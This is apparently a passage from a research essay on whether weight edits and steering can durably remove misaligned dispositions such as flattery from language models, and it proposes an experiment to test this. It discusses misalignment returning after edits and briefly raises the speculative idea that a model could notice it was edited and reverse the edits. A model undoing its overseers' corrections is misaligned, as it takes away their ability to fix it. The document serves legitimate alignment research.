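The best evidence for the second premise comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The paper reports three weight edits meant to remove a misaligned disposition after training, all of which left it in place. After the most precise edit, misalignment set in at the same dose as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the internal pattern that carried the misalignment had formed again inside the subspace the edit was supposed to clear. These results come from one author and one model, but they resemble what happens to many edited facts.

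A goal could be easier to erase than a fact if it depends on one number. After Ji changed the bonus for an ordinary promise from 12 to 2.5, no trace of the old value remained in that part of the model. But removing information from one place may not be enough in a large network. Glass and colleagues completely removed the refusal direction from the outputs of the edited matrices in the three Llama models, yet supervised fine-tuning still restored about half of the lost refusals. Fine-tuning may have reactivated old circuits elsewhere in the network, or the models may have learned to refuse again from the examples in the data.

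The repair-shop assistant would also keep much of the knowledge it needs to seek approval. It still has to recognise when a customer is annoyed, because an accurate answer helps little if it drives the customer away. The old goal could therefore return once this knowledge starts to determine what the assistant says instead of how politely it says it.

The developers could test whether the old goal had survived by comparing the edited assistant with one trained from the start to seek accuracy. If both began equally accurate but the edited assistant learned to flatter after 200 rated chats and the other needed 2,000, the edit probably left part of the old goal in place. If they learned equally fast, the ratings alone could explain the return of flattery.

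The 2023 post raises the more speculative possibility that a sufficiently complex model could infer that someone had edited it, notice that its knowledge had become inconsistent, and try to reverse the edits.

### An experiment that would decide between the views

Glass and colleagues suggested a study that would vary the share of opposing data. If it also included factual edits, it could directly test whether findings about factual edits hold for edits of goals.

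The experiment would start with copies of one model that tends to agree with customers' mistakes. Researchers would edit some copies to change facts about electronics, and use embedded steering on others to weaken the tendency to agree. Both kinds of edit should change the same matrices by the same total amount. For steering, the norm of the change to a matrix W is |a|·‖dᵀW‖, which researchers can adjust through the strength a. If steering changes a matrix by 6 units and a typical factual edit changes it by 2, they can write nine facts at once, which gives a combined norm of 2 × √9 = 6 if the nine changes are perpendicular. Both kinds of edit should also work about equally well at the start, since an edit could disappear just because it was weak.

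One control group would receive no edit, to show what the later training does by itself. The other would receive random changes of the same size, as in Ji's experiments.

All the copies would then go through the same training on 100,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% would contradict the edit. A contradicting example would state an old fact or, for the disposition, agree with a customer's mistake. These examples should replace neutral ones of the same length, because Rao and colleagues found that differences in answer length could make a model seem to recover from misalignment quickly. In a further set of runs, 10% of the examples would agree with the edit. The 0% condition needs particular care for the disposition, because training on even an answer about a phone charger might reinforce flattery through the answer's tone.

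Researchers would measure how much of each edited behaviour remains, compared with unedited copies that went through the same training. They would also measure how much of the weight change remains and how well each edit transfers to new situations. They would test the facts with rewordings and implied facts, and the disposition with other products and topics and with customers who are right as well as wrong.

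| Measurement | If edited dispositions behave like edited facts | If later training decides what lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour with no contradicting examples | Both edits fade by similar amounts | The disposition lasts, even if the facts fade |
| Behaviour as contradictions rise to 10% | Both edits follow similar curves | The disposition's losses grow with the share of contradictions |
| Behaviour with 10% agreeing examples | Both edits gain similar protection | The disposition becomes stronger than it was just after the edit |

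The transfer results would test a separate disagreement, about how well edits of goals spread to new topics. If goals spread as poorly as facts, the edited disposition should be much weaker on new topics from the start. If dispositions instead depend on a few shared directions, it should be almost as strong on new topics as on the topics used to make the edit. Neither result would show how long the edit lasts, since an edit might spread widely and then disappear quickly.

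The weight measurements would show whether the two kinds of edit fail in the same way. If the changes stay in the weights while both behaviours disappear, training has probably altered the rest of the network so that the changes no longer affect behaviour. Applying each edit again after training would help check this. To test whether side effects accumulate, researchers could repeat the cycle of editing and training ten times and measure the model's general abilities after each round.

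When Glass and colleagues repeated one of their conditions five times, the refusal rate had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points across runs. If other conditions vary as little, five runs of each would be enough to detect differences of a few points.

Even then, the experiment would test a disposition, not necessarily a goal. To test for a goal, researchers could add customers who say they only respect people who argue with them. When such a customer suggests the right diagnosis, an assistant that seeks approval should disagree, while one that seeks accuracy should agree. When the customer suggests a wrong diagnosis, both should disagree. An assistant with only a habit of agreeing would agree both times.
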